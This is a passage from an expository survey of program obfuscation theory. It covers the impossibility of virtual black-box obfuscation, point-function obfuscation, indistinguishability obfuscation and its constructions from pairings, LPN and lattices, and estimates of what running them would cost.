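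The definition allows only yes-or-no answers because longer ones would make it trivially impossible to satisfy. The attacker could output the obfuscated program itself, and a simulator usually can't write an equivalent program from queries alone.

VBB obfuscation would not protect the four-digit PIN in the door function, because a simulator can find it with ten thousand queries. In general, if a few queries are enough to work out the whole function, there is nothing left in the code to protect.

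### A lock and a tester

In 2001, Barak and six co-authors, including the Russell Impagliazzo of the five worlds, proved that no VBB obfuscator works for every program. Like the halting proof, theirs gives one program the code of another. Choose two random 128-bit strings, a and b, and write, roughly in C:

```c
bits lock(bits x)      { return x == a ? b : 0; }
int  tester(program p) { return p(a) == b; }
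```

The first program is like the door function with a very long PIN, except that it returns the secret b instead of 1. The second runs any program it receives on the input a and checks whether the answer is b. (A full version stops p after a fixed number of steps, so that the tester always finishes.)

Someone who has obfuscated copies of the lock and the tester can run the tester on the lock. The tester returns 1, because the obfuscated lock must still return b on a. If the lock is replaced with a dummy that always returns 0, the tester returns 0, unless b happens to be 0. So this person can tell the lock from the dummy.

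Someone with only black-box access to the two programs can't do this. The lock returns 0 for every input except a, and any program they write and submit to the tester would return b on a only by luck. Even if they made 10^18 queries a second for a year, they would have about one chance in ten trillion of getting anything but 0.

The attacker therefore answers differently for the lock and the dummy, while every efficient simulator answers almost identically for both, which violates the definition. Better scrambling would not help, because the tester's result depends only on what the submitted program does, and the attacker doesn't have to understand either program.

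### From two programs to one

The VBB definition concerns a single program, so the proof needs one more step, which is to combine the two:

```
both(0, x) = lock(x)
both(1, p) = tester(p)
```

Anyone with an obfuscated copy of `both` can get a working lock by setting the first input to 0 and a working tester by setting it to 1, then run the tester on the lock. This completes the proof for programs that accept inputs of any length.

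Circuits need more work, because a circuit has a fixed number of input bits. The lock that the attacker extracts is the whole combined circuit with one input fixed, so it still contains all the tester's wiring. Its description is therefore too long for the tester's input.

Barak and colleagues solved this with a tester that never has to receive a whole program. It contains a secret encryption key and answers three kinds of request:

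1. It gives out the bits of a, each one encrypted.
2. It accepts two encrypted bits and an operation such as AND, decrypts the bits, applies the operation and returns the result in encrypted form.
3. It accepts a list of encrypted bits, decrypts them and, if they match b, reveals a.

An attacker who has the lock's circuit can now go through it gate by gate. If the first gate calculates the AND of the first two bits of a, the attacker submits those two ciphertexts with the instruction "AND" and receives the gate's output, still encrypted. After the last gate, the attacker has an encrypted copy of b, and the third request turns it into a. The size of the circuit no longer matters, because the tester handles one gate at a time. (Fully homomorphic encryption would allow similar calculations without the tester, but here ordinary encryption is enough because the tester has the key.)

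Someone with only black-box access to the lock can't see its gates. They could run other circuits on the encrypted a, but wouldn't know which circuit produces b.

Adding a third component, which returns the tester's complete code to anyone who enters a, makes the result much stronger. An attacker with any program that computes the same function as the combined one, however scrambled, can find a, use it to get b and the tester's code, and write out the original program exactly. No efficient method can do this with black-box access alone.

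The encryption in this proof requires one-way functions, which nobody has proved exist. But if they don't exist, neither do efficient VBB obfuscators. Such an obfuscator could take a program that returns a secret bit on one secret input and produce code from which nobody could efficiently recover the bit. The code would be easy to produce but hard to reverse, so the obfuscator would itself provide a one-way function. An efficient VBB obfuscator for all programs is therefore impossible in all five of Impagliazzo's worlds.

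### What the theorem leaves open

If one-way functions exist, the theorem also rules out obfuscators that have unlimited time, try to hide only one particular bit, or are allowed rare errors. They all fail on the same specially built programs, but not necessarily on every program.

Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived". Hardly anyone who wanted to protect a program would add a component that reveals its secret to anyone who can supply a working copy. But designers can't avoid the problem by keeping their programs simple. Assuming that factoring is hard, the counterexample fits into circuits only a fixed number of layers deep, and any class of circuits too simple to contain it would also exclude many programs cryptographers want to hide. They also construct encryption and signature schemes that are secure in ordinary use, but whose key anyone can calculate from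 any program that encrypts or signs with it. A designer therefore has to argue separately for each kind of program that obfuscation can protect it.

People have drawn two wrong conclusions from this theorem. One is that obfuscation is useless. An article in EEJournal says of programs in general that "There's always something you can glean by watching and probing". But watching and probing are black-box access, which even perfect VBB obfuscation allows. The theorem is about what someone can learn from the code beyond that. A message quoted in *crypto question* (Daw, 2002) had already warned that the result doesn't necessarily apply to the programs people want to hide in practice.

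The theorem also doesn't show that a clever enough AI could read any program. The attack on the lock and tester is a fixed procedure that a very simple program could carry out, so greater intelligence doesn't help. The theorem gives no method for attacking programs without such a built-in weakness, so an AI would need to find one elsewhere.

### Password checks and other point functions

Cryptographers think they can hide a password check, a simple program that accepts exactly one input and rejects all others. Such a program is called a point function. *Positive Results and Techniques for Obfuscation* (Lynn, Prabhakaran and Sahai, 2004) gives the simplest construction, which stores only a hash R(x) of the password x and compares it with the hash of whatever someone enters.

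Their proof treats R as a random oracle, an imaginary hash function whose output for each input is chosen independently at random. The stored value then looks random to anyone who has not tried x itself. A black-box user could test the same guesses by typing them in, so the obfuscated program reveals nothing extra. An attacker can do little better than try a list of likely passwords, although that is enough to find a weak one.

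A real hash function is a short public program, so its outputs can't be truly random. Cryptographers have constructed schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real function in its place. A proof for real programs needs a hardness assumption instead. Ran Canetti gave such a proof in 1997, based on a strong version of a standard assumption about discrete logarithms. In *On Obfuscating Point Functions* (2005), Wee used a one-way permutation, which is a one-way function that never gives two inputs the same output.

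An ordinary one-way permutation is not enough, because it might reveal the first bit of the password and still be hard to reverse. Wee assumes that for some constant c, an efficient attacker program of size s can recover a random n-bit input with probability at most

s^c / 2^n

Ordinary cryptography requires only that an attacker's work, meaning running time divided by the chance of success, grows faster than every polynomial. Wee requires it to be close to 2^n, the work needed to try every input, and doesn't argue that this is reasonable. The result is also slightly weaker than full VBB, because the simulator may need to be larger to match the attacker more closely, and needs a built-in list of the few passwords whose hashes reveal too much.

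Some assumption of this strength is unavoidable. Wee proves that point functions would be impossible to obfuscate if circuit satisfiability (deciding whether any input makes a circuit output 1) could be solved substantially faster than by trying every input. Suppose an attacker knows all but 100 bits of a 1,024-bit password, and a new method takes about 2^√v steps for v unknown bits, multiplied by a factor for the circuit's size. An attacker with the code would need about 2^10 steps times that factor, while one with only black-box access might need 2^100 guesses.

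OpenAI's algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is not such a method. It works on formulas of a restricted form, and the usual translation of a circuit into that form adds a variable for every gate. Szeider also calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input that fits in a computer's memory.

Researchers have extended the positive results to a few other kinds of program. Wee's method can check whether an input begins with a secret string, and Lynn and colleagues built fairly complex access-control systems in the random-oracle setting. In *Obfuscating Point Functions with Multibit Output*, Canetti and Dakdouk hide programs that return a secret message when someone enters the right password. Essentially the only way for an attacker to learn about the message is to search for the password, even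 if the password comes from a small range.

The lock in the impossibility proof is a program of this kind, since it returns b when given the input a. So cryptographers can hide the lock on its own, but no method can hide it from someone who also has the tester. The safety of an obfuscated program can therefore depend on what else the attacker has.

### When the attacker has other information

In 2005, Goldwasser and Kalai argued in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* that any useful definition has to allow for an attacker who already has related information. In one of their examples, Alice gives her assistant Bob an obfuscated program that decrypts only her messages about travel. A month later, she gives him another that decrypts only messages about recruiting. Both contain the same key, so the second program has to stay secure even though Bob has the first. The stronger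 definition gives the attacker and the simulator the same extra information, called auxiliary input, and again requires them to do equally well.

This requirement rules out obfuscating much more natural programs. Goldwasser and Kalai proved, without any hardness assumption, that at least one of two groups of programs is impossible to obfuscate when the extra information may depend on the hidden program. The first group includes standard encryption and signature programs whose random choices come from a secret key. The second consists of programs that reveal a secret bit to anyone who solves a public puzzle.

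*The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) proves that the first group is impossible if witness encryption exists. Witness encryption locks a message so that anyone with a solution to a chosen puzzle can open it.

Suppose the obfuscated encryption program is a million bits long, and its answers to a chosen set of inputs total two million random-looking bits. Someone who knows the program then locks a secret so that it opens only for a program of at most a million bits that gives all those answers. Anyone with the obfuscated code already has such a program. Someone who can only submit inputs and see the answers can collect all two million bits but can't compress them into so short a program. Truly random data doesn't compress, and no efficient method can tell these answers from random data.

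Bitansky and colleagues also covered the case where the extra information is chosen before the key. Here they assumed that indistinguishability obfuscation, a weaker kind of hiding than VBB, exists. If it does, another kind of obfuscation is impossible.

Bitansky and colleagues also examined a gap in the original definition, which requires that a simulator exist for every attacker but not that anyone can find it. An attack might therefore work in practice without giving anyone a way to solve the underlying hard problem. A stronger definition requires one universal simulator that works for any attacker when given the attacker's code. They proved that this is equivalent to security with auxiliary input, essentially because an attacker's code can contain any extra information. The same encryption and signature programs therefore fail to meet this definition too.

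These results are less damaging in practice than they sound. In the attack with witness encryption, the attacker can learn part of the key only if someone who already knew that part put it in the locked message. The attack proves that having a short working program gives an advantage over black-box access, but it doesn't let an AI extract a key from the code alone. Still, a designer can't promise full VBB security for such a program if they can't control what else an attacker may have.

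Password checks avoid this problem. A password check is a point function, which rejects every input except the correct password, so its outputs don't look random and are easy to compress. Goldwasser and Kalai proved that any obfuscator that works for point functions still works when the attacker has extra information, provided that the password is random and the information doesn't depend on it.

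## What does the strongest achievable obfuscation hide?

No obfuscator can turn every program into a virtual black box, so cryptographers need a weaker goal. Barak and colleagues suggested one, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), in the same paper that proved this. It requires only that nobody can efficiently tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs of equal size that compute the same function. *Obfuscation* sums this up as "hiding the code, not the data".

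For twelve years nobody had a plausible way to build such an obfuscator for general programs. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* gives a construction that is secure if four problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. It is still impractical. According to Vitalik Buterin's *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), a program protected by the mainstream schemes would take longer to run than the lifetime of the universe.

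### Two programs for one function

These two C functions both calculate the square of a + b:

```c
unsigned f(unsigned a, unsigned b) { return (a + b) * (a + b); }
unsigned g(unsigned a, unsigned b) { return a*a + 2*a*b + b*b; }
```

Given the inputs 3 and 4, `f` squares 7 and `g` adds 9, 24 and 16, so both return 49. `f` needs fewer gates as a circuit, so the user first pads it with gates that do nothing until the sizes match. Suppose someone tosses a coin, obfuscates `f` for heads or `g` for tails, and gives the result to a reader, who may run it and analyze its code in any way. With iO, no efficient reader can guess the coin toss correctly noticeably more than half the time.

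Formally, O is an indistinguishability obfuscator if O(C) always computes the same function as C and if, for every efficient attacker A and all circuits C₀ and C₁ of equal size with C₀(x) = C₁(x) for every x,

| Pr[A(O(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C₁)) = 1] | ≤ a negligible amount

Here A's answer of 1 could mean "this was `g`", and "negligible" has its earlier meaning, with n as the security parameter. VBB obfuscation would also satisfy this definition, because `f` and `g` look identical to anyone with only black-box access. According to Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), the main open question in the field is whether any obfuscator satisfies the definition against attackers with quantum computers.

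The two circuits must agree on every input. A door function for the PIN 4931 and one for 1234 disagree on two inputs, so the definition guarantees nothing about that pair. But the guarantee doesn't require anyone to be able to prove that the circuits agree. Barak gives the example of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. One program searches for two primes that add up to n, and another answers "true" for every even n above 2. If the conjecture is true, their obfuscations must look alike, even if the person running the obfuscator doesn't know whether it is.

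This works for circuits, whose inputs have a fixed length. For programs that accept inputs of any length, *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) studies a narrower guarantee. It covers only pairs of programs that can be proved equivalent in Cook's Theory PV, a weak formal system of arithmetic.

iO immediately hides anything that has no effect on a program's answers, such as a credit card number in code that never runs. Replacing the number with zeros changes neither the size nor the function, so the two obfuscations look alike and the number is safe. This can also work against software makers. If a maker puts an invisible mark in each customer's copy to trace piracy, and the mark doesn't affect what the program does, a pirate can remove it by obfuscating the copy again.

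### Why no other obfuscator hides more

In 2007, Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum proved that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator is the best possible one, meaning that its output leaks no more than any other program of similar size that computes the same function. The lecture notes *Program Obfuscation II* give a short version of the argument.

Suppose someone invents an obfuscator B that seems to hide more than an indistinguishability obfuscator O, and that B(P) is always 100 times as large as the original program P. We can pad P to that size and apply O to both the padded program and B(P). The two inputs have the same size and compute the same function, so nobody can tell the outputs apart. A reader who can efficiently extract a fact, such as one bit of a key, from the obfuscated padded program can therefore also extract it from O(B(P)). But anyone who has B(P) can apply O to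 it, so B never hid that fact.

B could be any method, efficient or not, including an AI that writes far more confusing code than people can. B might produce smaller or faster programs than O does, but it couldn't hide more than O does when applied to a padded program.

The theorem also extends existing results to iO. For example, cryptographers think they can give password checks VBB protection. If they are right, iO hides the password just as well, provided the user pads the program enough first.

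### The smallest equivalent circuit

A "best possible" obfuscation can still be very poor. With unlimited time, an obfuscator could go through all circuits from smallest to largest, alphabetically by description within each size, and output the first one that computes the right function. It would output the same circuit for `f` and `g`, so the difference in the definition is zero, even for an attacker with unlimited computing power. This argument needs no hardness assumption.

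With the door function's PIN, 4931, written as the 13-bit number 1001101000011, this obfuscator produces a circuit of 13 AND, OR and NOT gates. They check that six particular bits are all 1 and that the other seven are all 0. This is the smallest circuit that computes the function, and finding it by brute force would be slow because there are roughly 10^33 ways to wire that many gates. The circuit keeps no trace of how the programmer wrote the check, but anyone who sees it can read off the PIN. A check for a random 128-bit password would reveal the password just as plainly.

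If P equals NP, the smallest circuit can be found efficiently, so efficient iO would exist even in that world, known as Algorithmica, where no cipher with a short key is safe. To hide a secret, a designer has to combine iO with something that is hard to reverse, such as a one-way function.

This doesn't contradict Goldwasser and Rothblum's theorem, even though a password check that stores only a hash surely hides the password better than 13 gates in plain view do. Their proof requires the reader to run O, so it doesn't apply to an obfuscator that takes astronomically long. If P equals NP, the reader can run O but can also reverse the hash, so the stored hash protects the password no better than the 13 gates do.

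### Hiding a key inside a public program

Barak explains why iO at first looked useless for protecting keys. Proving that obfuscation hides a program's key seems to require an equivalent program that doesn't leak the key. But anyone who had such a program could publish it unobfuscated.

Amit Sahai and Brent Waters found a way around this in 2014. In their public-key encryption scheme, the public key is an obfuscated program that anyone can use to encrypt a message. *Program Obfuscation II* suggests this is probably what Diffie and Hellman had in mind with their "one-way compiler".

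The first of the scheme's two ingredients is a pseudorandom generator G, which stretches a random string into a longer one that no efficient method can tell from a truly random string. Here G turns 128 bits into 256. It has at most 2^128 outputs among the 2^256 strings of that length, so a random 256-bit string is almost never an output of G.

The other ingredient is a puncturable pseudorandom function F. The values F(K, y) look random to anyone without the secret key K. The owner of K can make a punctured key, which computes F(K, y) for every y except one chosen input y*. The value F(K, y*) must still look random to someone who has the punctured key.

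A tree built from G does this. Applying G to K gives a string whose two halves are K0 and K1. Applying G to K0 gives K00 and K01, applying it to K1 gives K10 and K11, and so on. For three-bit inputs, F(K, 101) is the string K101. To puncture the key at 101, the owner hands out K0, K11 and K100. Anyone can calculate the other seven values of F from these strings, but getting K101 would require K10 or a string above it in the tree. With 256-bit inputs, the punctured key consists of 256 strings.

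The owner keeps K secret and publishes an obfuscated version of this program, where m is a 128-bit message and r is a random number that the sender picks:

```
encrypt(m, r):
    y = G(r)
    return y, F(K, y) XOR m
```

To decrypt, the owner calculates F(K, y) and applies XOR again. G is essential. If the program skipped it and returned r itself, an eavesdropper could run the public program with the same r and a message of all zeros to get F(K, r), which decrypts the original message. No obfuscation could prevent this, because the attack uses the program only as a black box.

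Now suppose that an eavesdropper has the public program and a ciphertext consisting of y* and c*. The security proof changes what the eavesdropper receives in four steps:

1. Replace K in the program with a key punctured at y*, and store the missing value F(K, y*) beside it for use when y equals y*. The program still computes the same function, so after padding, iO ensures that an efficient eavesdropper can't notice the change.
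2. Replace y* with a random 256-bit string, in both the ciphertext and the program. Nothing else depends on the r that produced y*, so an eavesdropper who noticed would have found a way to distinguish G's outputs from random strings.
3. Delete the stored value and make the program return an error when y equals y*. With probability at least 1 − 2^−128, the random y* is not an output of G, so no choice of r leads to it. The program then never reaches the changed line, its function stays the same, and iO hides this change too.
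4. Replace c* with a random string. The program now contains only the punctured key, so F(K, y*) looks random, and combining it with the message works like a one-time pad.

After the four changes, nothing the eavesdropper holds depends on the message, so anyone who could learn about the message from the real ciphertext would have to notice at least one of the changes. The public program must also hide K, since anyone who extracted K could decrypt everything.

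This resolves Barak's puzzle. A program without the crucial value exists, but only for a y* that no sender could produce. The program therefore couldn't protect real messages, and the proof uses it only because an eavesdropper can't tell such a y* from a real one.

Sahai and Waters designed their program to make this proof work. A company can't take an existing program that contains a key, apply iO and assume that the key is safe. *Program Obfuscation II* gives the example of a program that contains a decryption key, decrypts two encrypted bits, applies a logical operation and encrypts the result. Publishing an obfuscated version would let anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it themselves, which is called fully homomorphic encryption. VBB obfuscation would make this secure, but the proof with iO also needs an encryption scheme with "lossy" keys, which look normal but produce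 ciphertexts that contain no information about the message. Researchers have proved that the usual techniques cannot build fully homomorphic encryption from iO and one-way functions alone.

### What stays visible

The holder of an obfuscated program still has black-box access to it and learns an upper limit on the original program's size. *Obfuscation* points out that the program also can't stop anyone from copying it. A door program that locks users out after three wrong PINs would therefore offer little protection, because an attacker could make each guess on a fresh copy.

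A reader can learn some functions from queries, meaning that an efficient procedure can choose inputs, see the outputs and then write a program that computes the same function. Suppose a bank's secret scoring program multiplies 50 facts about an applicant by 50 weights and adds a constant. Entering all zeros reveals the constant. Entering 1 for one fact and 0 for the rest, then subtracting the constant, gives that fact's weight. After 51 queries, the reader knows the whole formula, and iO can't prevent this.

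A very capable AI could have an advantage with ordinary software, much of which calculates familiar things such as taxes, postage or loan payments. The AI might recognise the rule from a few answers and choose further inputs to test its guess. It would lose this advantage with a function like F, because if F is secure, no efficient reader can predict its value on a new input, however many other values that reader has seen.

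Some functions are hard to learn from queries, but every program that computes them reveals their secret, as with the combined lock and tester. The attack that extracts the secret also works on a copy protected with iO. This doesn't violate the definition of iO, because the attacker recovers the same source whichever equivalent program was obfuscated, and so can't tell which one it was.

### What a reader could still understand

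iO does not stop a reader from predicting a program's outputs, one of the four senses of understanding, because anyone with enough computing time can run the program. Whether a reader can extract a secret depends on the program, as the public key and the scoring formula show.

Explaining the method is harder. With `f` and `g`, the reader can easily work out that the program squares a sum, but not which formula the programmer used. Hiding the method matters more when the algorithm is valuable. Barak and colleagues imagine that Alice discovers a faster way to factor numbers and wants to sell Bob a program that uses it without revealing how it works. A circuit has no loops, so its size reflects all the work it does, and the circuit for a slower factoring method is much larger. The definition of iO compares only circuits of equal size, so if every circuit as small as Alice's gives away her idea,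 the obfuscated one may too. She could hide her method completely by padding her circuit to the size of the slow one, but then Bob's program would be as slow as the old method.

Deciding whether a program ever does a given thing can become impossible in practice, even for a very simple program. Here are three doors, where x is a 128-bit password and y is a fixed 256-bit number stored in the program:

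```
door A:  return 0
door B:  return G(x) == y      (y chosen at random)
door C:  return G(x) == y      (y = G(s) for a secret password s)
```

Door A never opens. Door B almost certainly never opens, because a random y is almost never an output of G. So A and B compute the same function, and after padding, iO makes their obfuscated versions look alike. B and C differ only in how y was chosen, and a reader who could tell them apart could distinguish G's outputs from random strings. So no efficient reader can tell an obfuscated A from an obfuscated C, although C opens for anyone who knows s. A reader of C's source code would see a comparison that might succeed, but even an AI that examined every gate of the obfuscated version could not tell whether a password exists, unless it could break G or the obfuscator.

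## How is such an obfuscator built, and which hard problems does it rest on?

For years the available obfuscators were not sound. In 2013 Sanjam Garg and five colleagues published the first candidate for general programs. It rewrites a program as a long chain of matrices. At each step an input bit selects one of two matrices, and the product of the selected matrices gives the program's output. To hide the matrices, the obfuscator encodes their entries with a multilinear map. The map disguises numbers so that anyone can add them, multiply them a fixed number of times and test whether the final result is zero, but should learn nothing else.

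The weakness was in the small random errors that the known maps added to every encoding. When a calculation gives zero, the hidden value drops out, and the number the zero test examines depends only on the errors and the designer's secrets. An attacker who collects enough of these numbers can often solve for the secrets. Cryptographers call this a zeroizing attack. Designers repaired their maps and attackers broke several of the repairs, a process that *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* calls "tortuous". The 2013 design was also very slow. Banescu, Ochoa and colleagues (2015), in *Idea*, implemented it, measured its speed and output size, and found it "far away from being practical".

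### From encryption to obfuscation

In the 2020 paper, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai replaced these purpose-built maps with problems that cryptographers had already studied for other reasons. Their construction uses functional encryption as an intermediate step. In functional encryption, each key belongs to a function F, and its holder learns only F(message) rather than the whole message. A company could give its mail server a key that reveals whether an encrypted email is spam but not what the email says.

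To obfuscate a program P, one could encrypt P and publish a separate key for each input x that reveals P(x). With 128-bit inputs, that would take 2^128 keys. According to *Obfuscation*, two papers found nearly the same way around this in 2015. The holder builds up the input one bit at a time, as in the tree behind the puncturable function. For three-bit inputs, the path to 101 looks like this:

```
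published:                     Enc(P, –)
key 1 on Enc(P, –)   gives     Enc(P, 0)    and  Enc(P, 1)
key 2 on Enc(P, 1)   gives     Enc(P, 10)   and  Enc(P, 11)
key 3 on Enc(P, 10)  gives     Enc(P, 100)  and  Enc(P, 101)
key 4 on Enc(P, 101) gives     P(101)
```

The obfuscated program consists of the first ciphertext and the four keys. Its holder can follow any path but never sees P.

The first three keys have to perform encryptions, and each level performs two for the next. If encrypting a message took as long as running the function later applied to it, the work would double with every input bit and reach about 2^128 for 128-bit inputs. The encryption therefore has to be compact, meaning that the time to encrypt grows much more slowly than the time to run the function. The difficult part was building compact functional encryption from problems that people had good reason to think were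 hard.

### The hard problems

One ingredient is a pairing on elliptic curves. An elliptic curve lets people encode a number x as a point by adding a fixed starting point to itself x times. Anyone can add two encoded numbers, but recovering x from its point should be hard. A pairing also lets people multiply two encoded numbers, but only once, because the result is in a different group where the pairing no longer works. The 2020 paper assumes that someone who sees encodings of two random numbers x and y can't distinguish an encoding of xy from an encoding of a random number, in either of the two groups that the pairing takes its inputs from. Researchers first defined this assumption in 2005.

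Pairings let designers build functional encryption for any formula that never multiplies more than two hidden numbers together. Such formulas are far too simple to express a general program, so designers first replace each output of the program with a scrambled version that reveals only that output, and each bit of which depends on only a few hidden bits. The scrambling uses many random bits, and storing them all would make the ciphertext too long, so designers store a short seed and stretch it into the bits they need.

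The stretching requires a very simple pseudorandom generator, in which each output bit depends on a fixed number of seed bits, however long the seed is. Oded Goldreich proposed such generators in 2000. One version picks five positions in the seed at random for each output bit and calculates

y = a XOR b XOR c XOR (d AND e)

The assumption is that, for some constant τ above 0, a generator of this kind can stretch a seed of n bits into n^(1+τ) bits that look random. With τ = 0.1, a thousand bits become about two thousand. Each output bit is easy to calculate, but recovering the seed requires solving thousands of overlapping equations.

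Unfortunately, even this generator is too complicated for a pairing. In ordinary arithmetic a XOR b is a + b − 2ab, so the formula for y contains a term that multiplies all five bits. The main idea of the 2020 paper was to get around this with learning parity with noise (LPN), a relative of learning with errors. LPN also asks for the solution of linear equations, but while LWE makes nearly every answer slightly wrong, LPN leaves most answers exactly right and replaces a few with random numbers. Here is an example with the secret s₁ = 12 and s₂ = 7, where numbers wrap around at 101:

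| Left side | True answer | Answer in LPN | Answer in LWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3s₁ + 5s₂ | 71 | 71 | 72 |
| 10s₁ + 4s₂ | 47 | 47 | 46 |
| 2s₁ + 9s₂ | 87 | 44 | 88 |

With two unknowns, anyone can try different pairs of equations until the solution fits most of the others. With 10,000 unknowns and 1% of the answers wrong, a solver has to choose 10,000 equations that all happen to be right. The chance of this is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 in 10^44.

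The designers use LPN to hide the seed. They add each seed bit to the corrupted answer of one equation and publish the sum. If LPN is hard, the published numbers look random. Anyone can multiply these public numbers together as often as necessary without using the pairing. Except in the few places with an error, each seed bit equals the published number minus the true answer, which depends on the secrets s₁, s₂ and so on. Substituting this into the formula for y gives a mixture of public numbers and products of up to five secrets. There are far fewer secrets than seed bits, so the designers can calculate all products of up to three secrets in advance and encrypt them. The pairing can then produce any product of five secrets by multiplying two of these encrypted products.

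The errors still make some output bits wrong. Suppose a million output bits are arranged in a 1,000 × 1,000 grid and ten are wrong. The grid of corrections has only ten nonzero entries, so the designers can write it as the product of a 1,000 × 10 matrix and a 10 × 1,000 matrix. The two matrices contain 20,000 numbers instead of a million. Computing each correction again multiplies hidden numbers only two at a time, and the calculation is the same for every position, so it doesn't reveal where the errors are. The real construction has too many errors for one grid, so the designers divide the output into blocks and correct each block separately.

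The 2020 paper also assumed that LWE is hard. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2021) dropped this assumption, using a slightly different pairing assumption. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Bilinear Maps and LPN Variants* (Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) then replaced the separate assumption about simple generators with the assumption that a sparse version of LPN is hard. In this version, the numbers are bits and each equation contains only a few of the unknowns. The construction still needs three assumptions, but two of them are now forms of LPN.

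### Why ordinary hardness is not enough

All these constructions require the problems to be subexponentially hard. In this literature, that means, for some constant c above 0, an attacker who runs for 2^(λ^c) steps on a problem with security parameter λ has an advantage of at most about 2^(−λ^c). Ordinary hardness requires only that polynomial-time attackers have a negligible advantage.

The stronger requirement comes from the security proof. Suppose two programs f and g agree on every n-bit input. To show that their obfuscations look alike, the proof changes one into the other one input at a time. There are 2^n inputs, and an attacker might gain a tiny advantage ε at each change, so the proof guarantees only that the total advantage is at most about 2^n × ε. If we know only that ε is negligible, this bound may be too large to guarantee anything.

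With subexponential hardness, the designer can make ε small enough by increasing λ. Suppose c is 1/2, the program has 100 input bits, and the total advantage should stay below 2^−100. Then ε has to be about 2^−200, so √λ must be about 200 and λ about 40,000. Under the weaker assumption that c is only 1/3, λ rises to about eight million. These numbers leave out other losses in the proof.

A problem can be subexponentially hard even though a subexponential attack exists. For example, the attack on LPN that looks for error-free equations needs about e^√ℓ attempts when there are ℓ unknowns and the error rate is 1/√ℓ, which is slow enough for the assumption to hold for some values of c. An attack that took only λ^(log λ) steps would be faster than 2^(λ^c) for every positive c, so the proof would no longer apply. The problem would still be hard for polynomial-time attacks, and from that weaker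 assumption the 2020 paper still gets functional encryption, but not iO.

It is hard to see how a general proof could avoid this overhead. The definition applies only when f and g agree on every input, and the only known general way to check that takes about 2^n steps.

### What it would cost to run

*Obfuscation* groups these constructions and their relatives into a conservative family, whose running time exceeds the tenth power of the security parameter. With a parameter of 100, that is over 10^20 steps, which would take a computer about 3,200 years at a billion steps a second. With 120, the other standard value, it would take six times as long.

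These estimates are optimistic because they leave out constant factors and the size of the program. They also don't match the claim that running such a program would outlast the universe. But with an exponent of 14 instead of 10, the same computer would need over 300 billion years, more than twenty times the universe's present age. The exponent is high mainly because of the tree, where the program's holder has to run one complicated scheme's encryption algorithm inside another at each input bit. Vitalik hopes that researchers will remove these bottlenecks one by one, until an obfuscated program takes about a day to run on a powerful graphics card, which would be fast enough for some uses.

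Diamond iO, the second family, replaces the repeated encryption with matrix products. Vitalik explains that it keeps the hidden part of the program under FHE but lets the holder decrypt the answer and nothing else. To do this, it attaches every bit m in the calculation to an encoding

s(B − mG) + e

where s is secret, e is a small error, G is a fixed public matrix, and B is a public matrix for that particular wire of the circuit. As the holder combines encodings, the matrices B combine too, so the last one depends on the whole circuit. The holder can decrypt only if that matrix is the right one. Someone who runs a different circuit in order to extract the program ends up with the wrong matrix.

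Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, estimate that this makes the step from functional encryption to obfuscation at least 2^118 times faster. The whole program speeds up by less because it must still run the underlying functional encryption. They estimate that the improved step now takes less than 10^−31 percent of the total running time. Vitalik calls the total "planetary" instead of "galactic", but still infeasible. The team has implemented parts of the scheme. *Machina iO*, a 2026 roadmap from the Ethereum research group PSE, sets a goal of obfuscating programs with at least 64 input bits.

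This speed depends on newer assumptions. Besides LWE, the proof relies on "private-coin evasive LWE" and a new assumption called all-product LWE. For general programs, it also treats a pseudorandom function as an idealised object, much as other proofs treat a hash function as a random oracle.

The third family, local mixing, uses neither lattices nor elliptic curves. As Vitalik describes it, the obfuscator first rebuilds a circuit from reversible gates, which can run backwards. One such gate acts on three wires, A, B and C, and flips C unless A is 0 and B is 1. Two copies in a row cancel out, because A and B don't change and C flips either twice or not at all. The obfuscator can insert such a pair anywhere, move one copy away by swapping it with gates on other wires, and replace small groups of gates with equivalent groups. After many rounds, little should remain of the original arrangement.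 Other steps prevent a reader from running the circuit backwards or giving its spare wires forbidden values.

This resembles the junk code and swapped instructions of ordinary obfuscation, and it has the same basic problem. Nobody has proved that reading the result is as hard as solving some known problem. The designers reply that hash functions don't have such a proof either, and that people trust them because they have survived decades of attacks. They hope AI can do the equivalent of those decades of testing in a few years by attacking local mixing and suggesting improvements. That might work, but similar designs have a poor record so far. In a 2021 contest for white-box cryptography, attackers broke all 97 entries before the contest ended.

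### Broken assumptions and broken schemes

Refuting an assumption removes the argument that a scheme relying on it is safe, but doesn't necessarily give anyone a way to read what the scheme hides. An attacker can also break a scheme directly, which shows that it is unsafe whether or not it had a proof.

| Construction | What failed | Can an attacker now read what it hides? |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscators from multilinear maps | Several of the maps | Yes, for several versions |
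| Lattice obfuscators from circular security | The general form of two assumptions | Not by the published counterexamples |
| Witness encryption from evasive LWE | The private-coin assumptions | Not by the published counterexamples |
| Witness encryption from determinant programs | The schemes themselves | Yes, for sparse circuits |

Evasive LWE is an assumption about a hint that many lattice schemes publish. Ordinary LWE is the assumption that s·B + e looks random for a secret s, a public matrix B and a small error e. The hint is a matrix K of small numbers with B·K = P, which lets a user multiply s·B + e by K to get s·P + e·K. Roughly, evasive LWE is the assumption that this multiplication is the only useful thing anyone can do with K. If s·P with fresh errors would look random, then publishing K should be safe. In the private-coin version, whoever chose P keeps the random choices behind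 it secret.

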